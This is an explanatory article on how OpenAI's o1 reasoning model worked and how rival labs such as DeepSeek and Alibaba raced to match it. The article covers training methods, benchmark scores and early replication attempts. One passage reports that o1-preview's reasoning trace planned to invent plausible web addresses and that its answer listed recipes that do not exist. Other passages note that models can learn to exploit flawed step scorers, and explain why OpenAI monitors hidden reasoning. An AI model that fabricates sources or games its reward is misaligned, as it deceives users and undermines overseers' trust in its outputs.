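# The race among rival labs to match OpenAI's o1 reasoning model

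## What did OpenAI's o1 show, and what did OpenAI keep hidden?

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released an early version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the finished model on 5 December. Such systems are now called reasoning models, a term that o1-preview popularised, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China and Google in the United States produced comparable models within about four months of o1-preview's release, and the American companies xAI and Anthropic followed in February 2025.

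OpenAI had published o1's test scores and the general idea behind it, but not the method. Rivals could draw on the public demonstration, whatever they could learn from o1's outputs, published research, and their own strong language models. How much each of these mattered depends first on what OpenAI disclosed in September 2024.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a company has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and facts but can only continue a text. Further training turns it into a chatbot such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2024.

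In a talk recorded in October 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled an arithmetic problem that shows what older chatbots lacked. The problem asks how many kilos of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. In 2021 Parascandolo gave this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which answered 46, the number of bags. When asked to think about it first, GPT-3 wrote that the shop sold 203 kilos in the morning and 119 in the afternoon, then gave the correct total, 322. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. They help because the model takes in everything it has written so far before it produces the next token, so once it has written 203 and 119, it only has to add them.

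Prompts like "think step by step" had been common since 2022, but they were unreliable. In the same talk, Parascandolo showed GPT-3 working through a question about musical instruments and concluding that a piano is not one. People also rarely write down their inner monologue, so pretraining text contains few good examples for a model to copy. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For the potato sum, the rule could be one point for 322 and nothing for any other answer. Nobody has to write out the working, because training strengthens whatever habits tend to lead to 322. When an automatic check of the answer determines the reward, as it does here, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

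Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A user can use more of it by letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or by running the model many times and taking the most common answer. Such voting has caused a lot of confusion about scores. Suppose a model tries the potato sum 64 times and gets the correct answer, 322, 30 times, 46 20 times, and various other wrong answers 14 times. Its pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, is 30 out of 64, or 47%. Its consensus score, cons@64, is 100%, because 322 is the most common answer. If 46 had been the most common, the consensus score would be zero. Voting usually raises scores, so it isn't fair to compare one model's consensus score with another's pass@1.

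### What OpenAI released and what it only reported

On 12 September paying ChatGPT subscribers got two models, o1-preview and the smaller, cheaper o1-mini. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) limited users to 30 messages a week with o1-preview and 50 with o1-mini, but it loosened both limits within days. The models could not browse the web or accept files. Willison (2024) reports in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that outside developers needed the highest usage tier, which required having spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI.

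A third model, which OpenAI called o1, had the best results, but OpenAI did not release it that day. On 5 December, Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* that o1 had arrived alongside a $200-a-month subscription. The model's safety report, by OpenAI (2024), has the same date. Rivals could therefore read o1's scores twelve weeks before they could use the model.

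OpenAI put three tests at the front of its research post. AIME 2024 is a US competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, with fifteen questions to a paper and a whole number as the answer to each. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Codeforces is a website for programming contests, which rates contestants on an Elo scale like that of chess; OpenAI simulated its contests and allowed ten submissions per problem. The appendix to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) keeps the two kinds of score apart:

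| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | cons@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces | Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces | percentile of human contestants | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

OpenAI's product announcement was less careful, saying that GPT-4o solved 13% of problems on a mathematics qualifying exam and "the reasoning model" 83%. Those figures match the consensus scores, but the announcement didn't label them as such, and the 83% belongs to the unreleased o1. The model that ChatGPT subscribers could use that day solved 44.6% of AIME problems in a single attempt. In *OpenAI o1*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the announcement didn't clearly distinguish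 the models. A rival that "matched o1" on AIME might therefore have reached 45%, 74% or 83%.

The gains were also uneven. From o1-preview to o1, single-attempt accuracy rose by 30 points on AIME but by only 4 on GPQA, where the consensus score did not rise. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the GPQA questions and found that o1 outscored them, but warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Outside testing supports the gain in mathematics. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists 31% for o1-preview on a mock AIME, against 6% for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, however, it lists 50% for o1-preview, barely above GPT-4o's 49% and far below OpenAI's own figure, so the size of the gain in science is much less certain than in mathematics.

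o1-mini drew less attention and was arguably the better clue. In a separate post OpenAI (2024) gave it 70.0% on AIME and a Codeforces rating of 1,650, well ahead of o1-preview on both and close to o1. It fell behind on GPQA, at 60.0%, and on general knowledge. OpenAI explained that o1-mini was a smaller model with pretraining geared to science and mathematics, and that it had then gone through the same reinforcement learning as o1. A competitor could conclude that the method did not need the largest base model.

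### The two curves

OpenAI's research post also contained two small charts that people in the field have reproduced ever since. Both plot o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, the left one against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the right one against the compute o1 used to answer. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line in both.

The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means

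accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase buys. OpenAI had taken the numbers off the horizontal axes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless worked out that each chart covers a factor of about 100: Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the thinking-time line as rising from roughly 20% to 80% over that range, and the training line from about 33% to 66%. That makes b about 30 points for thinking time and 16 or 17 for training. Put another way, doubling the thinking time added some 9 points and doubling the training about 5. To climb from 20% to 80% by training alone would take, on Ord's estimate, 10,000 times the compute.

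Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that a log scale makes a line like o1's look better than it is, since each equal gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before, and that such growth is typical of brute force. Other researchers had run ordinary models hundreds or thousands of times on a problem, kept the best answer, and got lines of much the same shape. The essay's guess is still that o1 did better than brute force. The label on OpenAI's vertical axis, pass@1, gives some support for that, because it means o1 had to settle on a single answer without a marker's help. Keeping the best of a thousand attempts requires someone or something to recognise the right one.

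The left-hand line, which was still rising at the edge of the chart, was probably the valuable part for competitors. Laboratories considering a large investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning had until then had to guess how soon the returns would stop, and the chart showed them continuing over a hundredfold increase in compute. The right-hand line suggested a product, and in December OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* offered a version of o1 that used more compute on the hardest questions. Five months after the first announcement, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern for programming, where more compute for either training or answering consistently raised scores.

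The charts did not show how much it would cost to start. A hundredfold increase might have started from a few thousand dollars or from many millions. Ord later supposed that reinforcement learning had added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI had no figure for o1 and could only infer from similar models that o1's reasoning training was smaller than the largest training runs of the time. If rivals had known in September 2024 that the first steps were this cheap, they would have had even less reason to wait.

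OpenAI's staff gave further hints about how o1 was trained. They said openly that reinforcement learning had taught it to notice mistakes, split a hard step into easier ones, and give up on an approach that was not working. Jerry Tworek, who led the research, told The Verge that o1 came from "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a dataset made for it, according to Digital Trends. When someone at the October talk asked whether new training data could explain the improvement, OpenAI's Parascandolo said no, because the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm.

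For months it was unclear whether o1 ran an explicit search over many candidate solutions while it answered. OpenAI's results were ambiguous. Its highest AIME score, 93%, came from sampling 1,000 solutions and ranking them with a learned scoring function, and its entry in the 2024 programming olympiad also chose its submissions from a larger pool, but the ordinary o1 scores involved no such selection. *o1 a technical primer*, an outsider's reconstruction on the Alignment Forum, concluded that o1 did no explicit search and had learned to explore within a single chain of thought. An OpenAI employee partly confirmed this in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, o1's successor. In a message quoted in *o3 oh my*, the employee described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Until then, a rival could easily have put its effort into building an elaborate search system.

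### What stayed secret

The gaps in OpenAI's account were large, and they covered most of what an engineer would need in order to repeat the work:

- The reward. OpenAI did not disclose whether o1 earned points for correct final answers only, for individual steps as judged by a process reward model (a second model that scores each step), or for some mixture.
- The data. In the September system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) listed public datasets, material from paid partnerships and collections made in-house. It mentioned "reasoning data" among the public part and gave no sizes.
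- The base model. The same document has neither its name nor its size.
- The training compute, as the blank axes suggest.
- The raw reasoning traces, meaning the full text of o1's chains of thought. ChatGPT users saw a summary that another model had written.

Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's API did not see even the summary of its reasoning. They paid for every hidden token but were told only how many there were. Willison noted that OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 tokens for a demanding request.

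Researchers could use the token counts to measure how much reasoning o1 did, even though they couldn't see the reasoning itself. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, had o1-preview decode messages in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet by 13 places, which is common, or by 12, which is rare. On easy examples it did about equally well at both, but it used far more tokens on the rare version.

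### Why OpenAI hid the traces

OpenAI defended hiding the chain of thought mainly on safety grounds. Reading it might one day let the company check, for instance, whether a model was trying to manipulate a user. That requires the model to write freely, so OpenAI must not train the chain of thought to be polite or to comply with policy. The chain of thought may then contain things OpenAI would not want customers to see. OpenAI said in the post that it had weighed several factors, including user experience, the option of monitoring, and "competitive advantage", and admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

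Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and good reasoning traces would be ideal for it. Willison disliked the policy because developers could no longer see how the model handled a complicated prompt. Commenters in the *OpenAI o1* thread were more suspicious, and one relayed a suggestion that the talk of monitoring was mostly a cover for the commercial motive.

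OpenAI did monitor o1-preview's reasoning traces. For the September system card, it used GPT-4o to check about 100,000 of them for deception, which flagged 0.8% of the responses. When one user asked for more references about brownies, the trace included a note that the model could not retrieve real web addresses and should therefore write plausible ones, and the answer listed recipes that do not exist. A company would understandably prefer not to show such traces by default. But the safety argument is only a reason to leave the traces alone in training, and OpenAI could have done that and still shown them, with some embarrassment. Fear of copying is a reason to hide the traces whatever they contain, and it applied most strongly to the companies that were about to compete with o1.

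OpenAI did make an exception for a handful of examples. Its research post included complete traces from o1-preview on problems ranging from a cipher and a crossword to the acidity of a chemical solution. In the cipher problem, which became the best known, the model was given a line of coded text, told that it meant "think step by step", and asked to decode a second line. The model tries letter counts, anagrams and simple substitutions, dropping each as it fails. It eventually finds that each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For example, o and y, the 15th and 25th letters, give t, the 20th. The second line decodes to a statement that the word strawberry has three Rs.

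In another trace, the model was asked for a short program to transpose a matrix. It planned its steps and noted where the programming language was likely to cause trouble before it wrote any code. In a third, it was asked for a historical essay on making poisons from household materials, and it reviewed OpenAI's content policy to decide how much it could include. One LessWrong reader pointed out that in the mathematics example, the model began to state a fact it had not yet derived, then stopped and calculated it.

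A few such samples are not nearly enough to train a model on, but any lab running its own reinforcement learning could use them as a target. It could compare its model's output with the samples to see whether the model had begun to double back and check its work in the same way.

On the day of the release Willison predicted that other laboratories, including those that publish their models' parameters, would start to replicate some of the results. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days later. The main releases up to February 2025 were these:

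| Date | Model | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI |
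| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |

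## How much of the method was already public?

Researchers had published most of the ingredients of a reasoning model before OpenAI announced o1. A competitor reading the literature in September 2024 could have learned how to train a model on its own successful reasoning, how to run reinforcement learning efficiently on mathematics problems, and how much a model gains from more test-time compute. Step-by-step scoring and tree search were also prominent in this literature, and several of the groups that tried to rebuild o1 that autumn started with them.

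### Training a model on its own correct answers

Paying people to write out good reasoning is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to have the model produce it. They took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of questions that came with answers but no working. Then they ran a loop:

1. Show the model about ten questions with worked reasoning, and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question in the set.
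2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and throw the rest away.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model gets there, keep that reasoning too, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and go back to the start with the improved model.

GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it correctly solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers alone. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, almost matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On grade-school word problems, the method raised the score only from 5.8% to 10.7%.

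Two and a half years before o1, Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their filter was roughly equivalent to reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward of the potato example. They also found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not learn even arithmetic this way, because the method needs some correct answers to learn from. On multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and its bad reasoning then passes the filter.

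### Scoring each step

Checking only the final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Suppose a model correctly works out that 29 bags of potatoes weigh 203 kilos, then calculates the weight of the other 17 bags as 109 kilos instead of 119, and ends up with 312. The whole solution gets a score of zero, including the correct first step. A process reward model would give the first step a high score and the second a low one.

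OpenAI researchers had made the best-known case for this approach in May 2023, in a paper called *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one scorer on human judgements of individual steps and another only on final answers. The step scorer was clearly better at picking out correct solutions, and with its help the system solved 78% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. OpenAI also released the 800,000 step labels, under the name PRM800K. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, an online history of the field, DeepMind researchers had made the first systematic comparison of the two approaches in November 2022, but many people came to see the later paper as the forerunner of o1, a natural assumption because it came from OpenAI.

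The drawback is that the scorer is itself a model and makes mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training a language model to maximize its scores can teach it to exploit those mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that step scorers bring back the opacity and openness to gaming that automatic answer checks had removed.

### GRPO

DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its use in training a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek designed GRPO as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Labs already used PPO widely on language models.

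PPO and GRPO both judge an answer against how well the model usually does on that question. A correct answer carries little information if the model nearly always gets the question right, but is worth reinforcing if it usually fails. PPO estimates the model's usual performance with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model being trained, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward.

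Say the model writes G answers to a question, and answer i earns the reward rᵢ. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of four answers to the potato sum are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

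| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 46 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 322 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 312 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training now makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the two wrong ones less likely. In STaR, by contrast, the model learned nothing from failed attempts. If only one of the four answers had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves such groups out.

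The rest of the method stops the model from changing too fast. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The token adds ρ × A to the quantity that training is designed to maximise, but GRPO clips ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer started with a probability of 10%. Raising the probability to 12% increases that quantity, but raising it further adds nothing. For a token in a wrong answer that also started at 10%, lowering the probability below 8% adds nothing.

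There is also a penalty, D, for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one with which training began. If p is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model, then

D = p − ln p − 1

This is zero when the two models agree. If training has doubled the token's probability, p is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. Put together, training maximises

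J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, t runs over those tokens, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Taking the minimum means that the clip can cancel a benefit but can never hide a change for the worse.

Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. Their model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese-language test that had no questions in the reinforcement learning data. Other researchers have since kept the group comparison and simplified the rest. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, drops the drift penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based check.

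DeepSeek's 2024 version took its rewards from a learned model instead of using such a check directly. DeepSeek had trained that model on data labelled by whether the answers were correct. In tests on a smaller model, GRPO did better with step scores than with a single score for the whole answer. A reader would have concluded that step scoring was the way forward, but would also have learned that even PRM800K, with its carefully trained annotators, had errors in about 20% of its labels.

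DeepSeekMath reported that after reinforcement learning, the most common of several answers was correct more often, but the chance that at least one was correct had not gone up. Shao and colleagues concluded that the model had become more reliable at producing answers already within its reach, rather than fundamentally more capable. They suspected that plain sampling was partly responsible, and proposed trying tree search and better process reward models. They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while the mathematics trace that OpenAI published with o1 runs to almost 19,000. Anyone could use the algorithm from February 2024, but DeepSeek's results gave no indication of what would happen if a much stronger model were free to write for that long.

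### Thinking longer, and checking by program

The most direct published argument for test-time compute came a month before o1-preview. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of applying extra computing power to MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. The simplest was best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. The paper also tested having the model revise its answer several times in a row, and searching through partial solutions guided by a process reward model.

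The best strategy depended on the difficulty of the question. Revision suited easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close to correct, while hard ones could require trying several different approaches. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five bands by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best strategy for each band. This matched or beat best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute, although they did not count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty. With total compute held equal, the small model could outperform one 14 times its size on problems that it sometimes solved unaided. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped little, and a bigger pretraining run was a better use of compute.

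Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune one version of PaLM 2 to revise answers and another to judge steps, because even strong models of the time were poor at both. They expected future models to have these abilities built in. A few weeks later, OpenAI released o1, which broadly fit that description.

They also found PRM800K of little use. A scorer trained on it was easy to exploit, even with plain best-of-N, probably because the labels were for solutions by GPT-4, not PaLM 2. Instead, they judged each step by having the model finish the solution from that point many times and counting how often it succeeded. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise warns that scorers trained on one model's solutions often give inaccurate rewards to another's. A rival that wanted step scores would therefore have had to build most of the scoring system itself.

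In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry system, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step, and DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on the proofs that passed. But it found those proofs with a search algorithm related to the one in DeepMind's game-playing systems, and people had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof was good evidence that reinforcement learning could produce difficult mathematics when every step could be checked, but it did not show how to build a model that reasons in ordinary English.

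The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" came into use after OpenAI announced o1. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, introduced it in November 2024 with Tülu 3, a family of open models whose training data, code and recipe it published. In the last stage of training, the institute used automatic checks instead of the usual learned reward model. Tülu 3 came out within days of DeepSeek's preview, too late to have influenced it. It mattered more to later groups, because it gave them a name for the method and working code.

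### The first attempts to rebuild o1

Academic groups began trying to reproduce o1 almost at once, using these papers and the few traces that OpenAI had published. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first four weeks of work by a team centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team said they did not expect to match o1 and wanted to document what they tried, including the failures.

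The team began by counting words in OpenAI's eight examples. Harder problems generally had longer traces, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" tended to appear where o1 reconsidered or changed course. "Alternatively" occurs 21 times in the cipher trace. Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped how o1 worked through an equation. The team concluded that ordinary training examples show only a direct route to the answer, and that a model also needs to see wrong turns and recoveries. It called training on such examples "journey learning".

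To make the examples, the team built trees of possible solutions. A fine-tuned DeepSeekMath model proposed several next steps at each point, and a process reward model removed the bad ones. Without this pruning, three options at each of ten steps would have produced 59,049 steps in the last layer alone. An existing open step scorer was inadequate for difficult problems, so the team used o1-mini to judge the steps. A program then traced a path through each tree, following some wrong branches and backtracking, and GPT-4o rewrote the result as a continuous train of thought.

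This elaborate process yielded 327 training examples. A model fine-tuned on them scored 47.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 38.6% when the same model was trained on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. With a different starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. Eight points is a lot for so few examples, and the comparison is fair because the only difference was whether the examples included the detours. A further round of training on pairs of right and wrong answers added about one point at most.

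Even so, the best result was lower than the 51.7% that DeepSeek had reported in February for a model built on the same base. DeepSeek had tested on the full set of problems and fine-tuned on far more data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the trees worked better than GRPO. The project already relied on OpenAI's models for judging and rewriting, and in Part 2 the team distilled o1's outputs directly.

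*OpenR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extended the step-scoring idea in a software package released with its models and data. The package treats each reasoning step as a move and scores it with a process reward model, both in training and while the model answers. It labels steps without human help by repeatedly halving a faulty solution to find the first error. At answer time it can run best-of-N or beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions after each step.

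OpenR's performance on MATH problems improved by about 10% when a step scorer guided the search. Beam search had no clear advantage over the simpler best-of-N, and was worse when compute was limited. The reinforcement learning results were weaker. When OpenR trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem, finding the number of divisors of 196, the model's reward rose steadily and levelled off after about six hours. The reward also rose across the varied problems of MATH, but it fluctuated considerably. OpenR included GRPO, but applied it to the step scorer's estimates rather than to a check of the final answer, which Wang and colleagues noted made a stable scorer more important. Their models were small and their computing power was limited, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the scorer.

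In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still put search at the centre. *Scaling of Search and Learning* sets out a roadmap for reproducing o1, though they did not train a model themselves. The roadmap starts by giving a model human-like habits such as checking and correcting itself, then designs a reward, uses search to find good solutions, and trains on what the search finds. They chose search to implement o1's thinking because it improves with more compute and had worked for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. They also warned that more search at answer time can make results worse when the reward model has to score solutions unlike those it was trained on.

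These guesses were mostly wrong about how o1 answered questions, since it apparently ran no explicit search, but they were reasonable. OpenAI had published the leading paper on step scoring, DeepMind's successes in games and proofs had both involved search, and some of o1's best scores came from choosing among many samples.

### Did OpenAI give too much away?

In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "crazy" that the company had publicly described the principles behind o1. Others replied that DeepSeekMath and AlphaProof had already outlined them.

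The replies are largely right about the method. OpenAI's announcement did not contain an algorithm. DeepSeek had already written its own, and its DeepSeekMath paper explained more about how to write the training code than OpenAI's post did. The idea of rewarding a model for correct answers went back at least to STaR, and Snell and colleagues had measured the benefits of letting a model think for longer before o1 came out. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* similarly argues that all the parts were available by the middle of 2024, and that someone only had to assemble them and train at scale.

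But the papers did not show that the combination would work nearly as well as it did in o1. DeepSeek had gained five points on MATH with reinforcement learning and doubted that it added any fundamental ability. OpenAI's o1 scores and training chart supplied the missing evidence. For a lab deciding where to put its researchers and chips, that evidence was far more useful than another algorithm, and it is the best reason to take roon's complaint seriously.

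But the announcement was a poor guide to the details. Zeng and colleagues studied it closely and still thought three months later that search was the key. DeepSeek, which had proposed tree search and better step scoring in February 2024, tried both while developing R1 and could not get either to work well.

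## Which models first matched o1-preview?

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, released the first broad challenger to o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, on its chat website on 20 November 2024. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later. Both models beat o1-preview at competition mathematics, according to their makers' figures, but were weaker in science. Beyond users' impressions, there is little evidence of how they compared in other subjects.

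### DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview

DeepSeek (2024) advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH. Unlike with o1, users could read the model's chain of thought as it appeared. They could also send up to 50 messages a day for free, far more than OpenAI had first offered its paying subscribers, which puzzled some people who followed the field. The model's size is probably part of the explanation. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it used a smaller base model than DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters.

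DeepSeek published results on six tests, and its model beat o1-preview on three. On AIME it solved 52.5% of problems, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and on MATH 91.6% against 85.5%. Its Codeforces rating was 1,450 against 1,428. *Reasoning Revealed* calls all three leads substantial, but the Codeforces lead is small. Under the Elo formula, a 22-point advantage means an expected win rate of about 53% in head-to-head contests. DeepSeek's rating for o1-preview was also 170 points higher than the one OpenAI had published, so the two companies probably ran or scored the contests differently.

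The three losses came on GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and ZebraLogic. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house. DeepSeek's model narrowly won one programming test and lost the other, so it was at best level with o1-preview at programming.

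DeepSeek also published its own version of OpenAI's right-hand chart, plotting AIME accuracy against the length of the model's thought. Accuracy rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000. Since the length grew at least a hundredfold, accuracy rose by at most 23 points for each tenfold increase, compared with about 30 for o1 on Ord's reading of OpenAI's chart.

Users of the website could not set the thinking time, so they could not choose the version that scored 66.7%. It is fairer to compare that score with o1-preview's consensus score of 56.7%, which also took extra compute. DeepSeek's announcement had no equivalent of OpenAI's other chart, which covered training compute.

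### QwQ-32B-Preview

QwQ, short for "Qwen with Questions", came from Qwen, the language-model team at the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. It has 32.5 billion parameters and accepts prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Unlike DeepSeek's preview, it was available to download on the day of its release, so outsiders could test it as often as they liked. Alibaba chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and OODA Loop's *Alibaba releases an ‘open’ challenger to OpenAI’s o1 reasoning model* describes QwQ as the first o1 rival on such permissive terms. Other groups later trained models on its visible reasoning.

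QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. *o1-preview vs QwQ-32B-Preview*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site LLM Stats, shows QwQ ahead of o1-preview on AIME and behind it on GPQA. The same page lists QwQ at $0.20 per million output tokens and o1-preview at $60. Any hosting company could offer QwQ and undercut the others, while OpenAI set the price of o1-preview, so the 300-fold gap does not measure the difference in what the two models cost to run.

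The Qwen team's launch post, *QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown*, is unusually lyrical. It says the model's understanding "blossoms like a flower opening to the sun" when it has time to think (quoted in Willison, 2024, *QwQ*). The team was also frank about the model's faults. *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*, from The Decoder, reports that it could switch languages unexpectedly, get stuck in loops and struggle with common sense. Alibaba Cloud adds that it needed work on nuanced language.

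Willison, who downloaded QwQ as a 20-gigabyte file, ran into the first of these faults. He asked in English for SVG code that would draw a pelican riding a bicycle. QwQ replied in Chinese with a long essay on how to construct the picture, and after 227 seconds it produced a crude drawing in which he could tell the bird from the bicycle. It did better at counting the Rs in "strawberry", rechecking its first count by numbering the letters one by one and confirming that there were three. It also wrote decent-looking code for loading a data file into a database.

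### Four smaller projects

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, had announced a model called k0-math on 16 November, four days before DeepSeek's preview. In a statement carried by Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024), Moonshot said k0-math beat both o1-preview and o1-mini on Chinese entrance exams and introductory competition problems. It reached 83% of o1-mini's best score on AIME, in tests that KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* describes as internal. Marco-o1 came from a different Alibaba team and was aimed partly at questions without a standard answer. In *Marco-o1* (2024), Zhao, Yin and colleagues combined fine-tuning on chains of thought with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations of a partial solution and puts more effort into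 the promising ones. Some of their training examples came from Open-o1, another attempt to imitate o1, according to Zeng and colleagues. Kunlun Tech presented Skywork o1 on 27 November as the first Chinese model of its kind, according to TMTPost's *Kunlun Tech Launches Skywork o1* (2024), although Moonshot and DeepSeek had already announced theirs. The downloadable version was a small Llama model from Meta that Skywork had trained on "o1-style" data and released alongside process reward models. InternThinker, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chose explicitly among "meta-actions" such as recalling knowledge, planning and reflecting. When a reporter for Xinmin Evening News (2024) gave it a geometry problem from a national contest held that September, it recalled the formulas it needed, then checked each step as it worked out the volume of a pyramid.

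### What "matched" meant

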